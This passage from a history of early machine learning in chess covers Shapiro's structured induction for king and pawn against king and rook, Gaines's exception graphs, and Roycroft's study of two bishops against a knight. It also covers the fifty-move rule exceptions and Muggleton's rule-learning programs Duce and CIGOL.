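The single tree and the structured rule arrange the questions differently. One path through the single tree is 15 questions long, and a reader has to remember every answer along it to know which positions the last question concerns. The structured rule can also need many questions for one position (twelve in the printed example with the white king on g8). But at the end of each of its small trees, the reader can replace several answers with one, such as "there is no mate threat".

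The single tree also takes questions out of context. The experts devised "is there a skewer threat lurking?" for positions where White is in check. ID3 also uses it on a branch where White is not in check. It helps to sort the remaining cases there, but a player would have no reason to ask it. According to Shapiro, the examples that ID3 kept for the single trees were also far less often meaningful to an expert.

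Shapiro then tested whether the 61 examples were enough without the division. ID3 built 66 single trees from them, which on average classified 72.1 per cent of positions correctly, only ten percentage points better than calling every position a win.

### Measuring the division in bits

To put a number on the difference, Shapiro measured how much uncertainty about the result a rule removes. It is the same calculation as ID3's information gain, with the whole rule treated as a single question. Let *p* be the proportion of positions that White wins, and *a* the proportion that the rule calls won. Among the positions the rule calls won, let *p*₁ be the proportion that really are, and let *p*₀ be the proportion of wins among the rest. If *H*(*p*) is the entropy of a set with a proportion *p* of wins, then

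information = *H*(*p*) − [*a* × *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *a*) × *H*(*p*₀)].

In KPa7KR *p* is 0.619, so the starting uncertainty is 0.959 bits per position. A perfect rule removes all of it. A rule that always answers "won" is right 62 per cent of the time but removes none, because it gives every position the same answer. A rule that was right about 72.1 per cent of both the wins and the other positions would remove only about 0.14 bits.

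The 66 trees removed 0.151 bits of uncertainty on average, and the best removed 0.410. With the division, the same 61 examples gave a perfect rule, which removed all 0.959 bits. Shapiro credited the gain of 0.808 bits over the average tree, 84 per cent of the total, to the structure the experts had supplied.

The share credited to the expert's division depends on the scale, but it is large on each. In plain accuracy, calling everything a win falls 38 percentage points short of being always right. The 66 trees gained about 10 of those points, which leaves about 73 per cent of the gap for the division. Shapiro also counted examples, and the division saved 114 of the 175 that a single tree needed, or 65 per cent.

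Shapiro warned that some of the division's apparent benefit may come from the way ID3 works. In structured induction, ID3 chooses between at most seven attributes at a time. But with 36 attributes and only 61 examples, several attributes may separate a small group of examples equally well by chance, and ID3 can't tell which one matters. The division would make less difference with a program that handled such ties better.

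The comparison removed the experts' intermediate answers as well as the division. Each example an expert supplied for the double-attack tree came with the answer to that tree's question, whether a double attack delays queening. In the single tree, the same position was labelled only "won" or "not won". The 84 per cent therefore includes the experts' intermediate answers.

On the other hand, it leaves out the attributes, which both kinds of tree shared. The experts and programmers had found them by dividing the problem, and the structured rule had shown that they were sufficient. Shapiro did not know how he would have attempted a single tree without this earlier work.

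### What readability cost

Shapiro multiplied memory by time and found that the single trees took on average 0.114 kilobyte-seconds to classify a position, about 15.5 per cent less than the 0.135 taken by the structured rule. He thought the structured rule's extra use of memory and time was "a small price to pay for human understandability".

Some of the extra computation was avoidable. The tree for simple delays tests first for a mate threat, and that test starts with the longest routine in the whole rule, at 41 lines of code. The routine runs on 188,327 positions, but the mate threat settles only 821 of them. Testing for check first would settle more than 32,000. Shapiro proposed a faster order that would not change any verdict, but gave no timings for it. The tree for check also repeats a test from the top tree, whether White can take the rook safely. It runs this test on 34,062 positions,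 and the answer is always no. ID3 could not detect the repetition because it built each tree separately.

In the earlier experiment with king and pawn against king (KPK), the structured rule took 19.1 milliseconds per position, while 128 single trees took 23.9 on average. Only 36 of the 128 trees were faster than the structured rule, so a readable rule doesn't have to be slower.

### Seven tests in a line

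From these two endgames, Shapiro concluded that people can follow a decision tree if it has no more than about seven tests and is linear, so that they can go down it like a list.

The evidence for the linear shape is fairly good. Although nobody required it, every subproblem's tree in both endgames came out linear, while the single trees did not. Shapiro suggested that the shape may reflect how the expert thinks about the problem.

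The limit of seven tests per tree has less support. The KPa7KR group set it in advance and never exceeded it, so they didn't find out how experts would have coped with eight or nine. Two of the KPK trees had eight and ten tests, but Shapiro doesn't report comparing how well people read them.

Michie built both conditions into a programming language, CDL-1 (Concept Description Language 1), which he described in two internal memoranda in the winter of 1982–83. It was meant to accept only rules that a person could understand and apply in their head. Ivan Bratko wrote a program that produced valid CDL-1 rules and another that ran them, and Steven Muggleton, a colleague of Shapiro's, wrote a compiler. In CDL-1, the top tree for KPa7KR would look roughly like this:

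```
to partition position
   if rook_can_be_taken then won
   if simple_delay then not_won
   if black_controls_a8 then not_won
   if stalemate then not_won
   if delayed_skewer then not_won
   otherwise won
```

Each line has one test and one verdict. A programmer can't put a second test inside a branch, apart from a limited exception for tests with several possible answers, and has to name the branch and define it separately. This keeps the rules linear. But the grammar Shapiro prints sets no maximum number of lines, so it doesn't enforce the limit of seven.

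A grammar can't ensure that the names are meaningful either. A programmer could cut the 40-question tree into short lists called "branch_1", "branch_2" and so on, and the result would be valid CDL-1 but no easier to understand. Even the KPa7KR rule has a weak name like this. One of its basic questions is whether "a very simple pattern" applies, and the routine behind it covers a stalemate, a delayed skewer and a perpetual check (an endless series of checks, which draws). These have little in common except that the other questions don't cover them. The question settles only 34 positions, but a reader can't answer it without seeing the code.

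### Who found the rules readable

Shapiro graded the rules for brain-compatibility:

| Source of the answers | One large tree | Structured trees |
|---|---|---|
| Table | poor | good |
| Expert | not tried | excellent |

He expected the untried combination to do better than "poor". The person who built the rules assigned the grades by judgement, without using a scale.

The group tuned the KPK rule, rated "good", against a table, and the KPa7KR rule, rated "excellent", with a chess master, Kopec. Shapiro blamed the lower rating on the table, because the programmers had been tempted to patch attributes when using it. With Kopec as the judge, each attribute had to stay close to what he had in mind, because he would later have to say what was wrong with it.

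This is plausible, but the two rules also differed in other ways. KPK was the group's first attempt, it had a different expert, and two of its trees were longer than seven tests. One endgame for each method is too few to tell which of these differences mattered most.

Kopec is the only strong player whose opinion of the rule's explanations was recorded. He preferred the shortest of three printed explanations, but they concerned a single position, and he had already spent weeks trying to make the rule fail. His preference also does not show whether he could have judged positions using the rule from memory.

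Shapiro also wanted to find out whether the rule, translated into English, could serve as a training aid. The last appendix of his thesis is a "tutorial manual" for KPa7KR, which he translated by hand from the program's code. It gives nine short rules in chess terms, each with its conditions joined by "and" or "or", and he thought it could clearly be useful for teaching.

Three of the nine rules contain mistakes. The top rule leaves out the stalemate question, which settles 48 positions in the tree. The rule for double attacks leaves out the case where only the white king controls the square on which the rook would land. The tree rejects the double attack in all 5,476 positions of this kind that reach the question, but the manual accepts it whenever the rule's other conditions hold. The most serious mistake is in the rule for whether Black can soon attack the queening square. In the tree,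 any one of four conditions is enough, but the manual joins them with "and". Taken literally, this requires the black king to be on both the a-file and the eighth rank, which is possible only on a8. In the tree, the answer to this question is yes in 27,677 positions, and a learner who trusted the manual would have misjudged many of them.

Anyone who had tried the manual on a few positions with White in check would probably have noticed the mistake, so it seems unlikely that anyone had learned from the manual before Shapiro finished the thesis. But a player can find this mistake just by reading the rule and imagining the board, while a wrong branch in the 40-question tree would be much harder to spot.

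Shapiro's own progress is better evidence of learning. He was a club player who knew nothing about KPa7KR when the work started, and by the later stages he could discuss its complexities with Kopec as an equal. But he learned by building the rule, over weeks of inventing positions, arguing about failures and watching the trees change. Someone given only the finished rule might have learned much less.

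A proper test would have been easy to arrange, because Shapiro had the correct answer for every position. He could have given some players the manual to study, taught others in the usual way, and then asked both groups to judge new positions from memory. The thesis reports no such test. There is some evidence that people could understand the rules, but all of it comes from people who helped to make them. There is almost no evidence that anyone could apply the rules unaided.

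### Gaines's exception graphs

In 1995 Gaines published a reconstruction of the KPa7KR rule. Gaines called the original rule's nine trees "fairly difficult to understand" individually and incomprehensible when combined into one structure, although Shapiro had graded the same trees "excellent". Neither reports asking chess players who hadn't worked on the rule how readable they found it.

Gaines blamed the notation and proposed another, the exception directed acyclic graph. It consists of boxes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. A box can contain conditions, a verdict or both. The reader starts at the top with a default verdict, such as "White wins", and follows every arrow for as long as the conditions hold. Each new verdict along a path replaces the previous one. Because paths can join, several reasons can lead to the same exception, and a condition they share needs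 to appear only once, not on every branch as in a decision tree.

Gaines's program, Induct, built these graphs from examples. At the top level of the KPa7KR graph, White wins unless the rook can't be taken safely and at least one of the four obstacles in Shapiro's top tree is present. A linear tree is already a list of exceptions with a default at the end, so the new notation changes little for the small trees.

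Gaines then made two graphs of the whole endgame. He made the first by merging the expert's nine subproblems, which removed the names of the intermediate questions. Induct produced the second directly from the 3,196 cases, without the expert's division. The upper parts of the two graphs were largely the same.

Some of the differences made sense as chess. The direct graph added a condition to the delayed skewer, that White must not be in check, and Gaines thought the experts had probably intended this. The direct graph also did not test for stalemate. In the merged graph, stalemate accounted for 47 cases, but other paths covered 45 of them, and a rule in the direct graph about the white king on a8 covered the other two.

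The graphs differed most over 53 cases that were exceptions to the exceptions, where Black seems to have a defence but White wins anyway. Gaines suggested that there may have been too few of these for a program to find the right attributes. The limits of seven attributes and one screenful of code could also have forced the experts into artificial simplifications, so that the attributes no longer matched basic chess ideas.

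Gaines concluded that most of the expert's knowledge was in the attributes, and that the division added less. The apparent conflict with Shapiro's 84 per cent comes from the amount of data, since Shapiro's single trees had 61 examples and Induct had the correct verdict for all 3,196 cases. A program with that much data can work out which attributes belong together, but with very few examples it needs a person to supply the grouping. Gaines's result also doesn't show that the experts could have skipped the division, because they found the attributes by making it.

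It is harder to say whether the unreadability came from the problem or from the notation. In Quinlan's third rook-and-knight problem, much of it came from the notation, because the tree had to repeat the same questions on different branches. For KPa7KR, by contrast, Induct's direct graph has just over forty conditions, about as many as there are basic questions in Shapiro's nine trees or in the smallest single tree. With these attributes, the endgame seems to need about forty facts in any notation.

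The problem was therefore simple enough for a readable rule, but no notation made the rule much shorter. The nine trees and the exception graph help by reducing the number of facts a reader has to consider at once. Both still depend on attributes that a player recognises. Gaines's graphs label these with Shapiro's abbreviations, such as "dwipd = g", which means that the white king is too far from the square where the rook will give its final check. Gaines wrote that chess experts needed to examine the deepest exceptions in detail to find out why the two graphs differed, but didn't report that any had done so.

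## Two bishops against a knight: an endgame expert studies a complete table, 1983 to 1988

The only people known to have understood Shapiro's KPa7KR rule had helped to make it. John Roycroft, the endgame specialist who had already mastered rook against knight, attempted the harder task of learning a five-piece ending from its table, without a readable rule to study.

In 1983 Thompson asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to solve. Roycroft had no doubt that it should be king and two bishops against king and knight (KBBKN), because he had distrusted the accepted verdict on that ending for more than ten years.

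### The Kling and Horwitz position

Two bishops can force mate against a bare king, but one can't. White therefore has to win the knight without losing a bishop, and Black draws by exchanging the knight for either one.

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up that they believed was safe for Black. The knight stands on the square diagonally next to a corner (b2, b7, g2 or g7) and the king stands beside it. Suppose the black king is on b6, the knight on b7 and the white king on d5. White wants to move the king to c5, c6 or d6, but the black king guards c5 and c6, and the knight guards c5 and d6. A bishop can attack the knight, but if it takes the knight, the black king recaptures.

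Kling and Horwitz gave no analysis. They wrote that the bishops could not win against this set-up, "but they win in most cases". According to Roycroft's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), an article in EG, the endgame magazine he edited, every authority after them agreed. Strong players sometimes reached the ending, as in Pinter against Bronstein in 1978. In a world championship game of 1961, Mikhail Botvinnik had the knight against Mikhail Tal's bishops and was at one point one move short of the Kling and Horwitz position. He resigned soon afterwards.

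In a 1972 book, Roycroft showed that White could drive Black out of the corner. He couldn't tell whether Black could then set up the same defence in another corner, though he thought it looked possible.

Thompson's table, which had about 121 million entries for each side to move, settled the matter. It showed that White wins from nearly every position, apart from some where Black has a quick draw. In the longest win, White takes 66 moves to capture the knight. In the sample line that Thompson sent, Black reached the Kling and Horwitz position on move 21, and White won the knight 45 moves later.

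Roycroft wrote that people should not blindly trust computers in unexplored territory, but he found this demonstration convincing. He could play through a printed win and look for a better defence, although he couldn't check the whole table. Later tables have confirmed the result. Müller and Haworth write in *Rook versus Bishop* (2013) that two bishops generally win if players ignore the fifty-move rule.

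### Five phases, one of them unexplained

Roycroft asked Thompson for listings that showed every equally good alternative to each move. He used ten of these listings to work out five phases in the longest win.

| Phase | What happens | Approximate length in moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped bishop | 11 or 12 |
| 2 | Black retreats and sets up the Kling and Horwitz position in one of the corners | 14 or 15 |
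| 3 | White forces Black out of it | 8 |
| 4 | Black tries to set it up again, fails, and ends up on the edge near a corner | 23 |
| 5 | White wins the knight | 12 |

The first phase is easy to explain. A bishop trapped on h1 can only get out through g2, so the white king travels a long way to f1 or h3, both next to g2. The third phase also has a clear aim, since Roycroft knew of only four positions in which White ejects the black king and Black can't rebuild the defence in any corner.

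At the end of the fifth phase, White has the king on h7 and the bishops on c5 and h5, and Black has the king on f8 and the knight on e7. The knight can't move, because it shields its king from the bishop on c5. If White takes the knight at once, the black king recaptures and the game is a draw. White instead moves the king to h6. Black's only legal move is to put the king on g8, where it no longer protects the knight, and White takes the knight without losing a bishop. Mate follows three moves later.

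No book explained the 23 or so moves of the fourth phase. Roycroft described them as "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult" and wrote of their "excruciating slowness and mystery". In his summary of the phase, he described what Black tries to do and where Black ends up, but gave no goal for White. Without one, the phase can't serve as one of Michie's stages. It is also more than three times as long as the seven or so moves that Jansen's masters could see through in queen against rook.

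### Roycroft's two tests

From April 1984 to October 1985 Roycroft's employer, IBM, lent him to Michie's group. He described the work in his paper *Expert Against Oracle*, which Michie and Hayes-Michie attached to their 1988 report. He had chosen KBBKN because he thought it was too complex for a specialist to master thoroughly without help. The table also made it possible to measure exactly how well he played.

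The expert took two tests, each with ten positions that White can win. He studied privately for the first with only sample lines from the table, but could use the full table freely before the second. For any position, the table listed all the best moves and the number of moves left to the win.

| | Part 1 | Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | sample lines only | free use of the table |
| Won | 8 | 7 |
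| Not won | 2 | 2 (abandoned) |
| Lost to an operating error | 0 | 1 |
| Move efficiency | 38% | 51.4% |

Move efficiency compares the player's moves with the table's, so perfect play would score 100 per cent. By this measure Roycroft improved, but he didn't win more often. He won eight out of ten positions in the first test and, leaving out the one spoiled by the operating error, seven out of nine in the second, which is practically the same rate. With so few attempts, a player who wins fewer than half of such positions in the long run could win eight out of ten, and so could one who wins nearly all of them.

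The efficiency figure rewards speed, but a person may sensibly prefer a slow, safe method to a fast one that is hard to remember. A master whom the group later consulted about another ending wrote that players don't need the shortest solution, only "some organized procedure to which they can work". The figure also depends on the choice of test positions, since play may be harder at some distances from the win than at others, as it was in queen against rook. By the second test, Roycroft had spent more time on the ending and had already played ten positions against perfect defence, so he might have improved even without free use of the table.

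The first test is therefore the more striking one. Working from a few printed lines and his own analysis, Roycroft won most of the positions in an ending that books had treated as a draw whenever Black reached the right corner. His result shows that a human player can do this, but not how common the ability is. In a tournament game between Manotas and van Riemsdijk, the player with the bishops also broke the Kling and Horwitz position and won the knight.

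Roycroft also tried to put what he had learned into words. He judged positions partly by how far Black was from the Kling and Horwitz position, and he named other patterns, including the "pseudo-fortress", the "box" and "squinting bishops". These ideas covered a lot of the play and could still be useful as rules of thumb, although at least one of the table's best moves fitted none of them. If someone had made the ideas precise enough for a program to recognise, the table could have shown how useful each one was, as Jansen's later tests did for queen against rook.

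Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that Roycroft couldn't master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". While Muggleton worked on a program for the same ending, they looked for an ending that would be even harder for people.

### What happened to the fifty-move rule

Roycroft pointed out at once that a win of 66 moves without a capture conflicted with the fifty-move rule. FIDE, the international chess federation, already allowed a few exceptions. Haworth's *Strategies for Constrained Optimisation* traces how these exceptions changed.

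| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1978 | 100 moves for two knights against a pawn (KNNKP) |
| 1982 | 100 moves for rook and pawn on a2 against bishop and pawn on a3 |
| 1984 | 100 moves for rook and bishop against rook (KRBKR) |
| about 1988 | 75 moves for six endings, including KBBKN, in place of all the earlier exceptions |
| 1992 | 50 moves for every ending |

FIDE at first rejected Roycroft's proposals for further endings, according to *Endgames' EGTs causing rule changes* (Haworth, 2003). By 1988 Thompson's results had made the case much stronger, although they still came from a single source. Michie's group, by then at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, wanted to check another of Thompson's five-piece tables by building its own, but just loading his tapes took many months. In December 1988 the group was still planning the work.

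The new 75-move limit left little room for error in KBBKN. The longest win takes 66 moves with perfect play, so a player starting from there could waste only nine. Browne had wasted 19 of his fifty moves in an easier ending. Later tables showed that the limit was too low for KNNKP, where a win can require 82 moves without a capture or pawn move.

Computers then made the exceptions to the fifty-move rule look unworkable. In 1991 Stiller found that rook and bishop against two knights can take 223 moves to win. FIDE "gave up the chase", in Haworth's words, and went back to fifty moves for all endgames. According to FIDE's *The Saving 75* (2023), a text for arbiters, the long wins Thompson discovered often involved "seemingly random moves that defied human comprehension". There were also practical reasons for the change, since defenders get tired and tournaments have to finish on time.

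According to Haworth, about 11 per cent of White's KBBKN wins need more than fifty moves, so the fifty-move limit denies a perfect player only a small share of them. But a person who wastes moves will exceed the limit in many of the others. Correspondence players may consult tables, and the rules now let them claim a win directly from a table when seven or fewer pieces remain.

The 1982 exception followed a game that shows how well a master can play a long win with good preparation. At the 1979 Interzonal in Rio de Janeiro, Jan Timman had a rook and a pawn on a2 against Velimirović's bishop and pawn on a3. Müller and Haworth compared the game with modern tables and found that Velimirović could have drawn until move 68, when a wrong king move left Timman 36 moves from the win. Timman made 35 more moves before his opponent resigned and wasted only nine, or 0.26 per move, compared with 0.38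 in Browne's better game.

The endings differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Timman also had help that Browne lacked. André Chéron had published a long analysis of Timman's ending in 1948, and Timman and his assistant Ulf Andersson improved on it during adjournments. This human analysis identified which positions White should aim for, and a player could remember it at the board.

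### Thirteen masters and a 71-move win

After KBBKN, Michie and Hayes-Michie chose the ending of king and queen against king and two bishops (KQKBB). Thompson's table showed that the queen's side nearly always wins, which nobody had known for certain, and that the longest win takes 71 moves. Players had known since the eighteenth century of one drawn position, named after Giambattista Lolli, with Black's king on g7 and bishops on f6 and g6. The same arrangement also draws in other corners.

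Roycroft sent the 71 moves to 13 chess masters, analysts and endgame specialists and asked them to describe the main features in their own words. He enclosed his five phases of KBBKN as a guide. The report calls all 13 of them grandmasters, but its list gives the title to only four: Pal Benko, John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Timman. Only three replied. They asked that their comments not be used publicly, and the report prints the comments without names.

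| Reply | How it divides the win |
|---|---|
| First | no phases, only recurring features |
| Second | four phases, ending at moves 5, 24, 60 and 71 |
| Third | three phases, of 10, 33 and 28 moves |

All three said that White must keep Black out of the drawn corner position, but they agreed on little else. The first thought the white king was not very active and that White relied mostly on the queen, which often moved suddenly to the far side of the board. The second described a 19-move phase spent bringing the white king to the centre. The third compared the king to a shepherd keeping watch and the queen to a sheepdog doing an enormous amount of work.

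The second reply was by far the longest, and explained some of the moves well. After five moves the bishops on c4 and c5 form a barrier that leaves the white king only two squares, a4 and a5. White then plays the queen to f4, which leaves Black without a good waiting move. Black has to move a bishop to d3, which opens the barrier, and the queen pins that bishop against the black king from d2. Similar short manoeuvres occur throughout the win, but this respondent could see no pattern that would tell a player which one to use next, and suspected that there wasn't one.

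The same respondent also doubted that the phases were real. People might invent them when they interpret the play, and the whole win might be a single long manoeuvre. Every manoeuvre the respondent noticed was already familiar, but they admitted that this might be because unfamiliar ones are hard to notice. This is a good objection to using experts to find new concepts in a table, since they are most likely to find concepts they already know.

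Three replies are too few to show how masters in general see the ending, and ten people's silence is even harder to interpret. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had apparently awed the ten. That may be true, but the letter offered no payment for what could be days of work. Its example also encouraged people to look for phases, and it asked about only one line of play. Still, if the phases were obvious in the moves, the two people who found any should have put the boundaries in similar places. Their last boundaries are at moves 60 and 43, and in the second reply the moves around 43 are the middle of the hardest phase.

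Nobody tested whether either division would help a player win. The second respondent thought that teachers would have to "devise patterns, real or imaginary", and that the table's most important lesson was that the queen wins unless Black reaches Lolli's position. Players who had been inclined to accept a draw would now try to win, perhaps with some success.

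## Programs that propose the subconcepts themselves, 1985 to 1995

Shapiro's method made one endgame readable because people could say how to divide it. Nobody could say how to divide king and queen against two bishops, as the masters' conflicting replies had shown. Michie and Hayes-Michie called such a problem an "ultra-complex domain", one with too many combinations for people to develop adequate understanding or skill. Their examples from outside chess included finding routes, interpreting signals from many channels at once and controlling processes with many variables.

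Michie and Hayes-Michie argued that in an ultra-complex domain a program would have to invent both the intermediate ideas and the basic attributes, and then teach the result to human experts.

In an early attempt, A. Paterson used a statistical program to sort positions from king and pawn against king into groups, but the groups meant nothing to chess experts. Stephen Muggleton, one of Michie's doctoral students, thought the examples contained enough information to build rules, but not to show how the rules should be grouped.

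### Learning a plan from Roycroft's moves

Muggleton's own first attempt used sequences of moves, which contain more information than single positions because they show the order of play. *Inductive Acquisition of Expert Knowledge* (Muggleton 1986) adapted methods for working out a language's grammar from sample sentences. For example, given only the string *aabb*, one algorithm infers that the language consists of any run of *a*'s followed by any run of *b*'s. With chess moves in place of letters, the grammar becomes a plan with several stages. A program like ID3 then builds a small decision tree for each stage.

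Muggleton tried this on two bishops against a knight, with Roycroft as the expert. Roycroft chose the start of the longest win, where White has to free a bishop trapped on h1. The black knight on g2 shuts the bishop in, and the black king guards the knight. Moving the other bishop to h2, which keeps the black king away from h1, was easy to program by hand. The program had to learn the white king's walk from the far corner to h3, where it attacks the knight a second time.

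The king goes along the eighth rank from a8 to c8 and then down the diagonal through d7, e6, f5 and g4. When it reaches f5, Black's knight can check from e3, where it also covers g4. The king steps to g5, the knight has to return to g2 to keep the bishop shut in, and the king continues through g4 to h3.

Roycroft supplied sequences of moves with a commentary. Muggleton turned the descriptive phrases in the commentary into four attributes, such as whether the bishop can move, and the verbs into four actions. Six sequences produced a plan that also handled some positions Roycroft had not described, but it couldn't cope with bad play by Black, so Muggleton added seven more. The finished plan had five stages. The rule for the first stage was:

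1. If White can take the knight, take it.
2. Otherwise, if the trapped bishop can move, move it out.
3. Otherwise, if the king is on the diagonal that leads to h3, move it along the diagonal.
4. Otherwise, move the king along a rank or file.

Roycroft found the result intuitively correct. The stage with the most examples dealt with Black's delaying tactics, which were also the hardest part for Roycroft to describe.

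Muggleton gave no score for how well the plan played, and left open whether the method could produce perfect play. The plan's fifth stage is based on a single example, so its rule has no conditions. If Black leaves the knight unguarded at that point, the plan moves the king on without checking whether White can take the knight.

The plan also covered only part of the first and easiest of Roycroft's five phases. The program had worked out the stages using ideas from Roycroft's commentary. Neither Roycroft nor anyone else had such a commentary for the mysterious fourth phase.

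### How Duce proposes a concept

Muggleton's next program, Duce, could propose subconcepts itself. It starts with examples written as rules, each with a conclusion and a list of true-or-false conditions. It looks for repeated patterns that would let it rewrite the rules in fewer symbols, counting one for each condition and one for the conclusion. It has six ways of rewriting rules. It chooses the rewrite that saves the most symbols and asks a person to approve it.

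| Operation | What Duce does |
|---|---|
| Inter-construction | finds conditions shared by rules with different conclusions, and makes the shared group a new concept |
| Intra-construction | finds rules with the same conclusion that share some conditions, and makes the parts that differ alternative forms of a new concept |
| Dichotomisation | does much the same with rules for a conclusion and for its opposite |
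| Absorption | finds one rule's conditions inside another rule, and replaces them there with the first rule's conclusion |
| Identification | finds two rules that differ only because one has a concept where the other has a group of conditions, and makes the group a definition of the concept |
| Truncation | drops the conditions that rules with the same conclusion don't share |

The first three introduce a new concept, which the person has to name or reject. They only reorganise the existing rules, so they don't change any verdict. The other three make the rules apply to more cases, so the person has to say whether the wider rule is true.

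Black's two defences in Quinlan's third rook-and-knight problem can serve as a small example:

- Black survives if the three pieces are in line, the rook attacks the king, the rook attacks the knight, **the rook is next to the king, and the rook is unguarded**.
- Black survives if the three pieces are in line, the rook attacks the king, the rook attacks the knight, **the knight is near its king, and the white king is not next to the knight**.

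Each of the two rules has five conditions and a conclusion, so together they have 12 symbols. Suppose that after Duce's second proposal the user adds a third rule with four symbols: Black wins the rook if the rook attacks the king, is next to the king and is unguarded.

| Duce's proposal | Symbols | The person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black always survives when the rook attacks king and knight along a line (truncation) | 12 → 4 | No, Black sometimes loses the knight. |
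| The conditions in bold are two forms of one new concept (intra-construction) | 12 → 11 | Yes, call it "way out". |
| Black wins the rook whenever it attacks the king and Black has a way out (absorption) | 15 → 14 | No, guarding the knight is a way out but doesn't win the rook. |

The most tempting proposal, which saves eight symbols, is false. The useful one saves only one.

In a 1987 paper attached to Michie and Hayes-Michie's report, Muggleton showed that Duce's operations run ordinary deduction backwards. The two original rules can be deduced from the definition of "way out" and the rule that uses it. Duce starts from the original rules and proposes what they could have been deduced from. Muggleton proved that absorption and intra-construction alone can reach any set of such rules from some suitable set of examples, with fewer examples than rules to learn. The proof shows that suitable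 examples exist, but not that any given sample will do or that Duce will choose the right rewriting at each step.

### Duce and Shapiro's division

Muggleton (1987), in *Duce, an Oracle-Based Approach to Constructive Induction*, tested Duce on king and pawn on a7 against king and rook (KPa7KR), an endgame that Shapiro's group had already divided into subconcepts by hand. Duce received all 3,196 classified cases. Ivan Bratko and Timothy Niblett answered its questions and did not need to reject any of its proposals.

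| | Shapiro's rule | Duce's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the division | students and a chess master | the program, with two chess experts answering its questions |
| Cases used | 61 examples in the final trees | all 3,196 |
| Size | nine trees, 49 questions | about ten times larger |
| Shape | four levels of subproblems | similar |

Bratko found the new concepts meaningful, which is encouraging, but he and Niblett were unusually well placed to recognise them. Niblett had developed structured induction with Shapiro, and Bratko had suggested the shortest version of the rule's explanations. Duce also started from the 36 basic attributes that people had found while dividing the endgame, so it had to rediscover only the middle layer of concepts.

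Muggleton attributed the extra size partly to Duce's taking the best single step each time, since a concept may save little until several other rules use it. In the example above, "way out" saved only one symbol when it first appeared. Muggleton considered having Duce introduce a concept and use it wherever it fitted before counting the symbols. He estimated that doing this exactly would make the program about 1,000 times slower. An approximate version made the KPa7KR rule 20 per cent smaller.

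A test of Duce on a medical problem showed more clearly what the person contributes. The program was given 227 cases of children with learning disabilities, each with the results of about 100 clinical tests, and had to produce rules for judging whether the left parietal lobe of the brain was abnormal. The neuropsychologist, Dr Russell, answered 53 questions and rejected about ten proposals for every one accepted. The finished rules agreed with Russell's diagnosis in 43 of 48 new cases, or 90 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an expert system that Russell had built by hand.

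When Muggleton ran Duce on the same cases and accepted every proposal automatically, agreement fell to 25 per cent. Russell both answered the questions and supplied the diagnoses, so the 90 per cent measures agreement with one specialist, not accuracy, but the gap between the two figures is still too large to ignore. The KPa7KR examples covered every case, which left little room for false generalisations, whereas with only 227 diagnostic cases, most of the patterns Duce found were accidental or made no clinical sense.

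### What CIGOL added

Duce's conditions can't contain variables. The program can store "the white king is on rank 4" and "the black king is on rank 5" as two facts, but it can't express the idea that one rank is next to another. Michael Bain of the Turing Institute tried and failed to use Duce to learn which positions in king and rook against king (KRK) are legal.

Muggleton's next program, CIGOL ("logic" spelled backwards), extended the same operations to rules with variables and relations. Michie and Hayes-Michie print part of a session. The user first enters a position with the white king on c4, the rook on h1 and the black king on d5, which is illegal because the kings are next to each other. The user then enters the same position with both kings one rank higher, on c5 and d6.

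CIGOL first proposes that every position with the rook on h1, the white king on the c-file and the black king on the d-file is illegal. The user rejects this. CIGOL then proposes a new relation, "p39", that holds between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6. The user names it "adjacent". The relation covers only those two pairs of ranks so far, and the user must supply more examples to complete it.

Muggleton gave CIGOL a test of whether a pattern was likely to be real, so that it would not propose too many accidental patterns to the user. If a rule describes the examples in *k* fewer bits than the examples take up, the probability that random data would allow this is at most 2⁻ᵏ. A 100-bit rule would therefore replace 110 bits of examples by chance less than once in a thousand times. The test is a sensible filter for accidents, but it can still pass a real regularity that no chess player would find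 useful.

### Illegal positions with king and rook

Michie and Bain wanted to know whether a program could find a chess idea from raw data, without attributes supplied by an expert. Muggleton, Bain and colleagues (1989), in *An Experimental Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Formalisms*, set the problem of recognising illegal KRK positions with White to move. There are 64³ = 262,144 ways to place the three pieces, and about a third are illegal. The reasons are simple:

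- Two pieces are on the same square.
- The kings are next to each other.
- The rook attacks the black king, which must not be in check when it is White's turn.

Each example consisted of six numbers giving the file and rank of each piece, followed by a yes or no. For instance, "7 6 3 7 3 8 yes" means that the white king is on g6, the rook on c7 and the black king on c8, and that the position is illegal.

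Four teenage office workers who didn't know chess studied examples of this kind for several hours and found no meaningful pattern. They did much better when the researchers drew the positions on a grid. Michie adds in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* (1995) that Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst at Strathclyde University, found a complete and correct rule after two days' work with statistical tools. The task was therefore hard for untrained people but not beyond human ability.

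Michie and Bain gave the programs the same kind of data.

| Method | Information for each position | Training examples | Correct on new positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "legal" | none | none | about 66% |
| Decision tree | six numbers | 700 | 69.0% |
| Two decision trees | six numbers and the 15 differences between pairs of them | about 700 each | 98.7% and 96.7% |
| CIGOL, best of five runs | six numbers | 100 | 91.4% |

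The tree built from the six numbers alone had learned almost nothing. To detect that the rook and the black king are on the same file, it would have to test each file separately. A tree given the differences only has to check whether one number is close to zero. Bloomfield's diagonal line is the same case. Both successful trees ignored the original six numbers and used only the six differences that compare files with files or ranks with ranks.

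Those trees were accurate but hard to read, with 49 and 41 nodes. CIGOL's rule fits in eight lines. Three of them classify a position as illegal if the rook and the black king share a file, if they share a rank, or if the kings are on the same square. The other five are individual positions with the kings next to each other, which CIGOL had stored without finding what they had in common.

The best rule therefore did not contain the concept "adjacent", which CIGOL had proposed in the printed session. CIGOL treated the file and rank numbers as unordered labels, so it lacked the information that 4 is next to 5. It also couldn't learn exceptions, such as the white king standing between the rook and the black king. According to Michie and Bain, a rule that tests only whether the rook and the black king share a file or rank is right about 90 per cent of the time, so the rest of CIGOL's rule added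 very little.

The problem became a standard test for programs that learn logical rules. Imperial College London's *Learning rules from chess databases* describes a version in which the program is given the relation "adjacent" and the order of the files and ranks, so it no longer has to invent the concept that had made the problem interesting to Michie.

### Naming a concept that nobody has

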